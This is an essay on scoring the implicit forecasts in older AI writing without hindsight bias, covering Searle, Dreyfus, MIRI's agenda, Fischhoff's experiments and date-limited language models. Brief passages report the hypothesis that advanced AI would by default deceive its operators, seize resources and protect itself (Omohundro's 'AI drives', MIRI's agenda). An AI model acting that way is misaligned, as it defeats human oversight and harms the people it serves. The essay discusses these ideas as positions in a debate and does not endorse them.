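# Recovering the forecasts implied by older theoretical writing about AI, without hindsight bias

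## What counts as an implicit forecast

An implicit forecast is an expectation about future events that a text's argument requires or strongly suggests but does not state as a prediction. Much of the influential writing about artificial intelligence (AI) from before 2022 contains implicit forecasts. Its authors used concepts and thought experiments to reason about how an intelligent machine would behave, or about what no machine could do, and they seldom gave a date or a probability. Authors and critics now say that events have proved some of these texts right or wrong. Checking such a claim requires first establishing what the text committed its author to when it appeared, which takes most of the effort.

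An explicit forecast names an event and says when, or how probably, it will happen, so the problem hardly arises. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers forecasts its author made in five areas, including video games and mathematics. In each area, the author named a task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder task with about a 20% chance. One of the easier tasks was to play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. In August the author could give the status of all ten tasks.

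Compare a sentence from an imaginary essay of 2009: "To follow an ordinary conversation, a machine would need nearly everything else that a human mind can do." It has no date and no number, and it isn't even about the future. Still, anyone who believes it ought to expect some things and not others. The same thought can take three forms:

- As an explicit forecast: "There is a 90% chance that no program will hold an ordinary conversation before 2040."
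- As an implicit forecast: "Machines will learn to converse late, at about the time they match people at most other mental work."
- As a scorable commitment: "No program will pass for a fluent speaker in an hour's typed conversation with strangers while programs still fail at most office jobs."

A scorable commitment is a claim, drawn from a text, that is definite enough for later events to count for or against it. It doesn't need a date. The example above concerns the order of two events, and a fluent chatbot in a world of mostly unautomated offices would count against it. The explicit version adds a year and a percentage that the author never gave, so readers shouldn't score the essay on them. But the hour of conversation and the office jobs are also a reader's additions. A hostile reader could cut the hour to five minutes and make the essay fail years sooner, and a friendly reader could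 extend it to a week.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sets a precedent for this kind of extraction. It counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including conditional statements ("if X happens, so will Y") and claims that something is impossible. Its test is whether someone who accepts the statement should expect different outcomes than someone who rejects it.

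Armstrong and colleagues' hardest case was the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules so well that his replies pass for a Chinese speaker's. Searle argued that the man understands no Chinese, and that a computer running the same rules wouldn't either. He put no limit on what such a computer could do, so no observable event could contradict his central argument. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew three claims from the intuitions around it: that philosophical progress on the gap between symbols and meaning may help people design AI, that the symbol-manipulating programs of Searle's day would not succeed, and that a project with brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than one that copied only the mind's functions. They judged the first two correct because the field had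 moved away from symbolic programs, and thought it too early to judge the third.

That seems too generous to Searle. The field's move away from symbolic programs is evidence about whether those programs succeeded, but hardly about whether philosophy "may help", and it is difficult to think of an event that would count against a "may". On brain-like components, a supporter of Searle could now point to neural networks and a critic could answer that they run on ordinary computer chips, so both could say they were right even though the claim looks falsifiable.

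Some arguments imply no forecast that can be scored. Bruce Edmonds argued from a mathematical theorem that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that this still allows a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so the argument does not rule out AI, although it sounds as if it does. They also warned against overstating an opponent's claims and understating one's own, and advised looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim. The original author may reject that version, but they did not consider this a decisive objection.

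### The writing in dispute

The texts at issue are mostly essays and papers from about 2000 to 2021. Many come from the circle of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI says its first goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky had concluded that such a machine would not automatically share human values, and the institute turned to that problem, now called alignment. His blog posts from 2006 onward led to the discussion site LessWrong.

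The economist Robin Hanson described human history as a series of sudden accelerations, brought by hunting, farming and industry, and asked when the next would come and how fast it would be. He and Yudkowsky debated this at length in 2008. That year the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in a paper on "AI drives" that a machine with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and gather resources. Sceptical writing goes back further, to at least 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy. The 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots" belongs to the same broad tradition.

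MIRI's main research from 2013 was agent foundations, the largely mathematical study of what it would mean for an agent to reason and choose well, undertaken before anyone knows how to build the agent. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out its problems. How should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself? How confident should it be in a mathematical statement that it has not had time to prove? How can it trust a successor more intelligent than it is? Their model was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, since no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No machine could complete that search, but the description told programmers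 what their practical shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for intelligence in general. (Their agenda also covered how to correct a flawed agent and how to give it good goals, and Issawiki's *Agent foundations* notes that the name originally covered all of this.)

MIRI's agent foundations agenda is a research plan, but some of its claims can be read as implicit forecasts. It states that superintelligent agents would "by default" have incentives to take resources that humans use and to deceive their operators. It is much less committal about how AI would arrive. It describes smarter-than-human AI as likely decades away, but holds that the work makes sense whether it takes ten years or a hundred, and it allows that people might build such AI from poorly understood heuristics without any of the theory. That today's AI owes little to agent foundations therefore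 doesn't show that the agenda made a false prediction, though it may be a good reason to think MIRI spent its effort in the wrong place.

### Why the old texts matter again

Large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage, reached the general public with ChatGPT in late 2022, and both camps found evidence in them. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's chief executive conceded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "were more impressive than some of us expected". Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4's grasp of what people mean counts against MIRI's older statements about how hard it is to specify human values. According to Barnett, MIRI replied that critics had misread those statements. Barnett also quotes MIRI's Rob Bensinger, who granted that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted such language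 ability so early, before AI could match people at science in general.

Sceptics have also debated their own record. In Fortune (2025) the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalled warning in a March 2022 essay, "Deep learning is hitting a wall", that making models ever larger would stop producing worthwhile gains. Marcus has since judged the essay "bang on" in most respects, while admitting that he did not anticipate how well a system like Deep Research, an AI tool that compiles reports, might work. By contrast, the former journalist Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, retracted a 2015 article that had dismissed worries about AI as speculation. Matthews now thinks that reasoning about AI from first principles "turned out to work shockingly well".

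By late 2026 AI can do much of what professionals do at a computer, and in mathematics it has gone beyond what any human had managed. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) puts the best models in mid-2026 at about 83% on tests of knowledge work and about 80% on a software engineering benchmark. De Toffoli and Duede doubt the worth of proofs that people cannot follow, but their *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* lists a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September and solutions to hundreds of other open questions in October. On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language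 in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community has verified it.

Within days people were using the proof to grade old opinions. Aaronson's choice of title makes fun of the 2021 label. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stressed how much Alpöge had guided the work and denied that the result amounts to human-level general intelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that over three decades this problem "had been named, in advance" as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. We can test that claim by checking what people wrote before the event. Armstrong and colleagues, for instance, named the Riemann hypothesis in 2014 as an example of an insight whose date is very hard to predict, not as a warning sign.

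The answers affect more than reputations. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel complains that these arguments had redirected millions of dollars and many careers with too little scrutiny.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it matters that a theory came before the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the traditional distinction that a theory predicts a result if nobody had verified the result when the theory was constructed, and accommodates it if somebody had. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprise cannot have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes thought the special virtue of prediction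 "altogether imaginary", because a hypothesis proposed before the data usually has other reasons behind it, and its support comes from those reasons.

Patrick Maher's coin example shows why many people side with Whewell anyway. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down predictions for all hundred tosses before the first one, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Their lists are identical, yet nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. Maher's explanation is that the second person's successes are evidence of a reliable method. The same inference makes old AI writing interesting, and Matthews draws it openly, giving more weight to what one group expects next because its earlier expectations were borne out. Worrall (2013), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, disputes that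 Maher has found any scientifically significant role for the order of events in time. Whether or not Worrall is right, the example depends on the second person having written down a complete list of predictions, which an old essay doesn't provide.

The debate has produced two main tests of whether a fact counts as new for a theory. Under the first, temporal novelty, a fact is new if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory. Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos relied on this test, but critics objected that it makes a theory's support depend on when somebody happened to take a measurement.

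A fact has use novelty if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, whether or not it was already known. Elie Zahar proposed the idea in 1973, and John Worrall developed it. The standard example is the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers knew about long before Einstein explained it with a theory he had not built to fit it. Opponents such as Jarrett Leplin object that a theory's standing should not depend on what the theorist had in mind.

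Anyone who scores an old essay about AI in 2026 is scoring a reading of it, and the person who produced that reading may have known about the chatbots of 2023. An author writing in 2009 could not have known about them or used them, so both tests look too easy to pass when applied to the essay alone. Suppose a defender of the imaginary essay explains that "follow an ordinary conversation" always meant following it with real understanding, which chatbots lack. The chatbots are then novel with respect to the essay, but the reading accommodates them. Neither test can be applied until someone establishes what the essay predicted without using the outcome.

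### The method in outline

The procedure has six steps, and the order matters because each step limits the freedom to adjust the later ones.

1. Fix the record. Collect the original version of the text together with the comments, replies and talks of the same period, and set aside the author's later explanations. Armstrong and colleagues recommend this because people misremember their own failed predictions as successes, one symptom of hindsight bias.
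2. List the claims. Break the argument into separate statements about the future, and where the wording allows more than one meaning, write each meaning down.
3. Sort conditional from categorical. A claim about what a machine would do if someone built it in a certain way stays untested until someone does, while a claim that something will happen has no such shelter.
4. Assign probabilities. Independent readers estimate how likely the text makes each event, whatever they believe themselves. The "would need" in the imaginary essay might strike them as near-certainty or as a strong hunch.
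5. Judge outcomes. People who have not seen the text decide whether each event happened. Self-assessment won't do: when nine volunteers checked the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009, Armstrong and colleagues report, 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", whereas a review that Kurzweil had commissioned credited him with 102 out of 108.
6. Compare with a baseline, the probability that an informed person of the same period would have given without the text's theory. Alan Musgrave proposed something close to this in 1974, when he counted a consequence of a theory as novel only if the best rival theory did not share it. If most AI researchers in 2009 also expected fluent conversation to come late, then the chatbots count against the common opinion of the time as much as against the imaginary essay.

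## How knowing the outcome changes the reading of an old text

Readers today know about ChatGPT, so they can't read an essay from 2009 quite as its first readers did. Psychologists have measured the effect of knowing an outcome since the 1970s, and call it hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out judge that it was more foreseeable, or more clearly foreseen, than it was. A few years before that, historians of ideas described a similar mistake in how people read old books.

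### The experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the standard experiment in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students in Israel read a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The account left out how the war ended. Each of four groups also read a final sentence giving a different supposed result: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. A fifth group got no ending. Everyone then used the account to estimate how probable each of the four results had been.

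Fischhoff had students read an account of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and estimate each side's chance of winning. Students who weren't told the outcome gave the British a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave them 57%. Being told that the Gurkhas had won raised the Gurkhas' average from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases of psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an outcome rated it more likely than students who weren't told one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Most of the reported outcomes were false, so the students can't simply have been noticing real clues in the accounts.

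The students also rated how much each statement in the account had mattered. One statement was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students told the British had won rated it 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for those told no outcome and 4.1 for those told the Gurkhas had won. Knowing the outcome changed which statements seemed important, and it can do the same to someone reading an old essay before they have assigned any probabilities.

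Asking people to disregard the ending hardly helped. In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending and tried to answer as they would have without it, but knowing the ending still raised its estimated probability by 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed what other students who did not know the ending had answered, and the increase was 8.7 points. This third task closely resembles estimating what an author, or an informed person of the period, thought likely in 2009.

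*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested people's memory of their own predictions. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, subjects estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao or a visit to Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to the rest. After three to six months, 84% of them showed the bias for events they thought had happened, according to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. Many events they had originally called very unlikely did occur, but almost none of the outcomes were surprising according to the estimates they remembered.

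How large is the effect in general? Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small correlation of 0.17. A 2004 analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, which Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, in *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, summarise, covered 252 effects from 95 studies. Its average was 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't. (The two results are closer than they look: a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to roughly 0.35 standard deviations.)

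Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one success and two failures in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. In *Hindsight Bias*, a preregistered study of 431 Brazilians, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference, though an exploratory pooling of all their comparisons gave an effect of 0.12. The other failure, Pinto (2024), also looked at depressive symptoms and may not be independent of the Seda study. There is far more evidence for hindsight bias than this one design provides. But the size of the bias clearly varies, so it would be a mistake to subtract Fischhoff's average of ten points from a critic's estimate.

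Roese and Vohs (2012) point out in *Hindsight Bias* that learning from outcomes is useful when the lesson concerns present or future decisions. Someone who became less sceptical about AI after using ChatGPT was learning, not showing a bias. The same person would be making an error if they assumed that people could have known in 2009 what they themselves learned from using ChatGPT.

### Authors, critics and neutral assessors

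Roese and Vohs distinguish three forms of hindsight bias: distorted memory ("I said it would happen"), apparent inevitability ("It had to happen"), and apparent foreseeability ("I knew it would happen").

When an author recalls an old essay, the main risk is distorted memory, as with the subjects who misremembered their forecasts of Nixon's trips. Anyone can reread the essay, but there is often no record of what the author took it to imply, so errors in remembering that are harder to catch. Authors' later testimony about their essays therefore needs checking against what they wrote at the time. An author also has a reputation to protect. According to Roese and Vohs, people who felt in control of something that went badly tend to say that they could never have seen it coming.

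Bystanders, by contrast, tend to claim that they knew all along. In 1999 disappointed supporters of the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu showed more hindsight bias about his election loss than his opponents did. A critic of an old essay is a bystander in this sense, and the form of hindsight bias to watch for is the feeling that the outcome was foreseeable in 2009 and that the author should have seen it too.

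Even a neutral assessor, with no old prediction to misremember and little to gain from looking clever, has to make sense of what happened, and a good causal story makes its ending look inevitable. By 2026 there is a very good one about language models, in which more data and computing power steadily produced better chatbots. An assessor who has absorbed it will tend to set the period's baseline probability for that outcome too high. The assessor will then give too little credit to authors who expected the outcome and judge those who didn't too harshly.

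These assignments are a matter of degree, because the forms feed one another. Roese and Vohs themselves call the evidence for separating them sparse.

### Which remedies work

In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review of the field that began with the 1975 experiments, Fischhoff concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. An author or critic of an AI essay who is well read in psychology may therefore still be biased. Yudkowsky described the Gurkha experiment in *Hindsight bias*, a 2007 LessWrong post, so part of the community now arguing over its old forecasts has known about the problem for nearly twenty years, but that knowledge probably hasn't protected it.

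Expertise does not reliably reduce hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias.

Arguing for the opposite outcome helps reduce hindsight bias. In a 1988 study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians read a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias, though still some. Asking for too many reasons can backfire. People who struggle to produce ten reasons for an alternative conclude that it was far-fetched, so Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three. Imagining an alternative with a tidy cause can also increase the bias. For example, the thought "If the laboratories had not bet on larger models,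 chatbots would have come later" may strengthen the feeling that larger models were bound to succeed.

A reader could test a passage from an old essay by imagining a different outcome, such as language models stalling at their 2019 level and household robots arriving first. If a supporter would quote the same passage as a success in that case too, the passage doesn't predict what happened any more than it predicts the alternative, which is a reason not to score it.

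Blinding readers to the outcome removes the cause of the bias. Fischhoff used groups who weren't told the ending as the baseline for everyone else. Lehner and colleagues have compared people who read forecasts before the event with people who read them after it. For old AI texts, we rarely have readings from before the event, and it is too late to collect them because almost everyone able to follow the arguments knows about chatbots. Hiding only the particular result protects against the bias less than it seems to. In a replication study, *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) found the bias even when people had learned facts only about other things in the same domain. A reader who uses a chatbot every day is therefore at best partly blinded, even if they have never heard how a particular 2009 claim about machine translation turned out.

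### Foreshadowing in old books

Fischhoff quoted historians who had noticed that the past looks inevitable. Two other scholars had by then described how this impression affects the way people read texts.

In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), the historian of political thought Quentin Skinner attacked the "mythology of prolepsis", his name for treating the significance something acquired later as what the person meant at the time. For example, the poet Petrarch can't have climbed Mont Ventoux in 1336 in order to open the Renaissance, though later writers described the climb as its opening and that may be a fair account of its place in history. Skinner made a related complaint about scholars who debated whether Marsilius of Padua "anticipated" the separation of powers when he distinguished, in 1324, a ruler's executive role from the people's role in making law. Skinner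 replied that Marsilius could not have been contributing to that doctrine, because it grew out of an argument that began some two centuries after his death, about the fall of the Roman Republic.

The sociologist Robert Merton was more willing to accept that earlier writers sometimes do have an idea first, and in *On Theoretical Sociology* (1967) he distinguished degrees of priority. In an anticipation, the earlier idea overlaps substantially with the later one, but the earlier writer does not draw all the same implications. In an adumbration, the earlier writer only dimly foreshadows the later idea and draws practically none of its implications. Merton called the habit of searching old texts for such hints "adumbrationism".

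The history of natural selection includes both an anticipation and an adumbration. In 1831 Patrick Matthew, in the appendix to a book on timber for warships, described how better-adapted individuals survive and breed, and how this could produce new species. Darwin conceded that Matthew had seen the force of the principle, so Matthew's account counts as an anticipation. Darwin also cited a passage of Aristotle on whether teeth might have arisen by chance and survived because they were useful. Aristotle raised the idea in order to reject it, so the passage is a faint adumbration at most.

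The imaginary essay of 2009 could easily be read the same way. It claimed that conversation requires nearly everything else a human mind can do. That claim does not include learning from text, or the idea that conversation would be the route to the other abilities. An admirer in 2026 might still say that the essay foresaw language models, because programs trained to continue a text also learned to translate, write software and prove theorems. Unless the author drew such a consequence in 2009, the claim is an adumbration by Merton's standard and earns no credit as a forecast. The same test applies to a critic who finds a famous error "already present" in an aside.

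### Readers that cannot know the outcome

Since human readers can't forget what happened, some researchers have turned to language models. The easy way is to tell an ordinary model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. Some questions were settled before any model's training data ended, and the rest were settled after every model's training data ended. They told the models to use only what people knew before January 2023, and compared their Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the result (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better.

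If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap. The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also looked at questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered roughly that period, scored 0.136 on them, and GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. The two scored about the same on questions about events after both models' training data ended. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem. The models trained specifically to reason kept later facts out of it almost 99% of the time, yet had larger gaps than the others. Fischhoff got much the same result when he told students to disregard the ending.

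The expensive way is to train a model from scratch only on text from before the date. Two families of such models cover much of the period when the disputed AI writing appeared. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, and He, Lv and colleagues (2025) adapted it to follow instructions in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

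Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, used ChronoGPT to read statements and minutes of the US Federal Reserve, and their procedure would carry over to essays:

1. Give each document to the version whose training ended the year before. An essay from 2009 would go to the version that ends in 2008.
2. Ask a question with two possible one-word answers, and record the probability that the model assigns to each word instead of letting it write freely.
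3. Ask again with "N/A" in place of the document, and subtract that score. The remainder is what the document contributed, as opposed to what the model would have guessed anyway.
4. Repeat with three wordings of the question, and discard the reading if they disagree.

The third step is directly relevant to inferred probabilities. These are supposed to reflect the text regardless of what the reader believes, but human readers can't fully set aside their own opinions.

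Arunkumar and colleagues also found that models can beat chance without having learned the outcome. They gave models only a date and asked whether American economic growth in that quarter had been above or below 2%. On their measure, random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Date-limited models, which could not have learned most of the answers, still scored as high as 0.64 because their associations with dates and eras happened to match good and bad times. Six of seven modern models scored higher than the date-limited baseline, which is evidence that they remembered the outcomes. So if a modern model finds a successful forecast in an old essay, its answer should be compared with a date-limited model's answer to the same question.

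For now, date-limited models understand text poorly. Yan and colleagues' models can tell from a headline whether news is good or bad for a company's shares. That was enough to measure the effect of foreknowledge on 61,290 headlines, where it added 0.26 percentage points of next-day return for each standard deviation of the signal. But the models score about 23% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of broad academic knowledge, which is no better than guessing. Such a model seems unlikely to follow a long argument about what a superintelligent machine would want.

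Larger models of this kind exist, but their cutoffs are much too early for writing about AI. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model (roughly ten times the size of Yan and colleagues' models), on English text from before 1931. Short descriptions of historical events were less predictable to the model when the events came after the cutoff, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world with steamships and railroads.

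But talkie also has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. This is leakage, the presence of later information in a model that should have none. Levine and colleagues attribute it to misdated documents and to modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found that their own model had information about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. This happened because library catalogues sometimes date a journal by its first issue, so their training data included later volumes under the early date. Modern software can also cause leakage. Levine and colleagues found that newer programs for transcribing scanned pages tend to insert modern facts, and an early version of talkie, after training with a present-day model as its judge, began to answer in the style of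 internet lists.

Web search is no safer as a source of old text. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tests Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions, the filter returned at least one page containing important information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. A model's Brier score improved from 0.24 to 0.10 when it was given such pages. The paper proposes using frozen snapshots of the web instead. This matters for blog essays because a page first published in 2008 may have been edited since and may now include many years of comments.

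A leak spoils the method because the model is useful as a reader only if its training data excludes the outcome. If the data included even one retrospective article about the 2009 essay, the model may repeat that article's interpretation, and people will trust it as a reading made without hindsight. Low measured leakage is only partly reassuring. The better of Luo and colleagues' two chat versions correctly recalled just 6.2% of events from before its cutoff, so its 0.1% leak rate for later events may partly reflect poor recall in general.

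Asking the model who won a famous Go match in 2016 would catch a crude leak of later knowledge, but a change in a word's meaning is harder to catch. *NoLBERT* (2025) gives the example of "running a program", which meant organising an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century. "Agent" has shifted in much less time. In the theoretical writing of 2009 it meant anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, but most readers in 2026 will think of software that does tasks for them, such as booking flights.

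## Finding out what a text meant when it was written

Someone in 2026 who wants to know what "agent" meant in 2009 can look up how other people used the word that year. Many other questions about an old text can be answered in a similar way, by checking the text itself and what its author and readers wrote and said at the time. These sources often show that the author meant something narrower than people now remember.

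Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who compared AI research to alchemy, is a good author to practise on. He lost a chess game to a computer, and many people remember him for having predicted that computers would never play good chess. Confirming the loss is easier than establishing what he had predicted.

### Collecting the record

Finding out what a text originally meant starts with its earliest version. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI research had stalled and that digital computers could not process information in some of the ways people do. The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, issued the paper in December 1965, after Dreyfus had given an informal talk there on the same subject in August 1964. Seymour Papert, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), replied at length in *The Artificial Intelligence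 of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), where he notes that a printed version from 1967 contains major changes. Dreyfus followed with a book in 1972.

These versions have different dates, and sometimes a single sentence can be dated more precisely than its document. In the RAND paper, Dreyfus remarks that a deadline in November 1967 is only two years away, so he wrote that sentence well after the talk.

The next step is to remove whatever the author added later. The 1992 edition of Dreyfus's book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, opens with introductions from 1992 and 1979, and the original introduction starts on page 67. Anyone who starts at the front learns what Dreyfus thought in 1992 before what he thought in 1972. Online essays need the same treatment, preferably with an archived copy. For example, the note that Yudkowsky added in 2024 to a 2007 essay belongs in a separate file with his other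 later statements.

The next step is to collect everything else from the period, including comments, replies, reviews, talks, letters, and the author's other papers. Funding appeals are useful because an author asking for money usually has to say what it will achieve, though the author also has a reason to exaggerate. It makes sense to stop at the first event that could have changed the author's mind, which for Dreyfus and chess is the game he lost.

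Quotations need checking against their originals, because both sides in this dispute trimmed them. Dreyfus mocked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for saying in 1959 that chess machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle game. Papert looked up the passage and found that Wiener had admitted in the next sentence that when the machines go wrong they "go very wrong and commit absurdities". Dreyfus's opponents trimmed his own words in much the same way, as we will see.

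### Ranking the evidence

The sources will sometimes disagree, so it helps to decide beforehand which to believe. This is a reasonable order, from strongest to weakest:

1. The text itself. The author chose these words before knowing the outcome, and they are what readers had to go on.
2. The author's clarifications at the time. These can settle which of two meanings the author intended. They can't turn a plain statement into its opposite; an author who does that has made a new claim, with a new date.
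3. How informed readers took it. They knew the vocabulary and the background, but critics tend to simplify what they attack. Their evidence is best when a supporter and an opponent read a passage the same way.
4. The author's plans and bets. People are usually sincere when they spend money or years of work. But a plan can have many motives, and someone who buys fire insurance doesn't expect a fire.
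5. What the author says now.

An informed reader's interpretation from the time is better evidence of what a text committed its author to than the author's plans and bets are. Plans and bets would deserve much more weight if the question were what the author privately believed, since actions are harder to fake than words.

Ranking authors' present testimony low is harder to defend, because sometimes only they know what they intended. An author may remember which objection a paragraph was meant to answer, or which qualification an editor cut. If this testimony counted for nothing, a misread author could never correct the mistake.

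But the author's memory is subject to the distortions described earlier, and the author has an interest in having been right. People also tend to restate their old opinions in terms of their present ones, even when they are being honest. Even a perfect memory of an intention doesn't help much if the author never gave readers any sign of it.

Dreyfus later denied having claimed that AI's achievements were impossible. In *AI prediction case study 2*, the blog version of what they wrote about him, Armstrong and colleagues see "no reason to pay attention to later re-interpretations". It seems better to use such a statement to look for documents from the period, which count as evidence, and to give the statement itself very little weight if it points to none.

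### What silence shows

When the record doesn't mention an expectation, it may have been so widely shared that nobody wrote it down, or nobody may have had it. Supporters of an old text will prefer the first explanation if the expectation came true and the second if it didn't.

One way to tell whether a text relied on an expectation is to ask whether its argument works without it. Armstrong and colleagues apply this test to the philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument that a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain mathematical statement about itself, whereas a human could. They point out that the argument treats a real computer program as if it could instantly prove everything that follows from its rules. The argument depends on this assumption whether or not Lucas was aware of it. They therefore allow a reader to reconstruct assumptions that an author never consciously made, as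 long as the purpose is to find the real disagreement rather than to win the debate.

If the argument works with or without the expectation, a reader can look for occasions when somebody would have had to mention it. People tend to state shared background when they explain the field to newcomers, or when they are surprised by an outsider who denies what everyone else takes for granted. If such occasions arose and the expectation never appears, it probably didn't exist. Its absence is uninformative if there were no such occasions, and the expectation should then stay off the list of claims.

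For example, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, drew on a store of 700,000 grandmaster games (Martin and Williams, 2025, *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*). It gave a bonus to moves that strong players had made in the same position, and sometimes played such a move without any search. Dreyfus had discussed several ways a program might cope with the number of possible moves, including choosing some at random, but he didn't mention a library of master games, which would have belonged in that discussion. We can reasonably conclude that he hadn't thought of it, so it would be unfair to credit or blame him for a view about it.

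It also helps to check that a text really omits a topic. Papert complained that Dreyfus "never even considers questions of computational capacity", but Dreyfus wrote that only experiment could show how far "newer and faster machines", along with better programming, would push back the frontier. That is one sentence in a long paper, and Papert could fairly call it inadequate, but it would be wrong to score Dreyfus as having forgotten that computers get faster.

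### Dreyfus and computer chess

The only dated forecast about chess in Dreyfus's paper is Herbert Simon's. Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years. To compare this with the progress so far, Dreyfus reported that a program by Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. On page 10 he wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", and added that the world championship was only two years away, referring to Simon's deadline.

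The full passage is a progress report on Simon's forecast, and it may have been wrong even as a progress report. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, a program that five MIT freshmen started in 1959 could beat amateurs by the time they graduated in 1962. Four pages earlier, Dreyfus himself had quoted a description of two games by an IBM program as "passable amateur games". Papert noticed that Dreyfus's references came almost entirely from early work reprinted in anthologies, which could explain how he missed a student project.

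Dreyfus also made claims about the future of chess programs, based on an account of how people play. He argued that a good player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, guided by a vague awareness of the rest, and only then "counts out" moves and replies. A program, in his view, can only count out. The possibilities in chess multiply too fast for a program to count them all out, so programmers add heuristics, rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising moves. But any such rule will sometimes discard the winning move.

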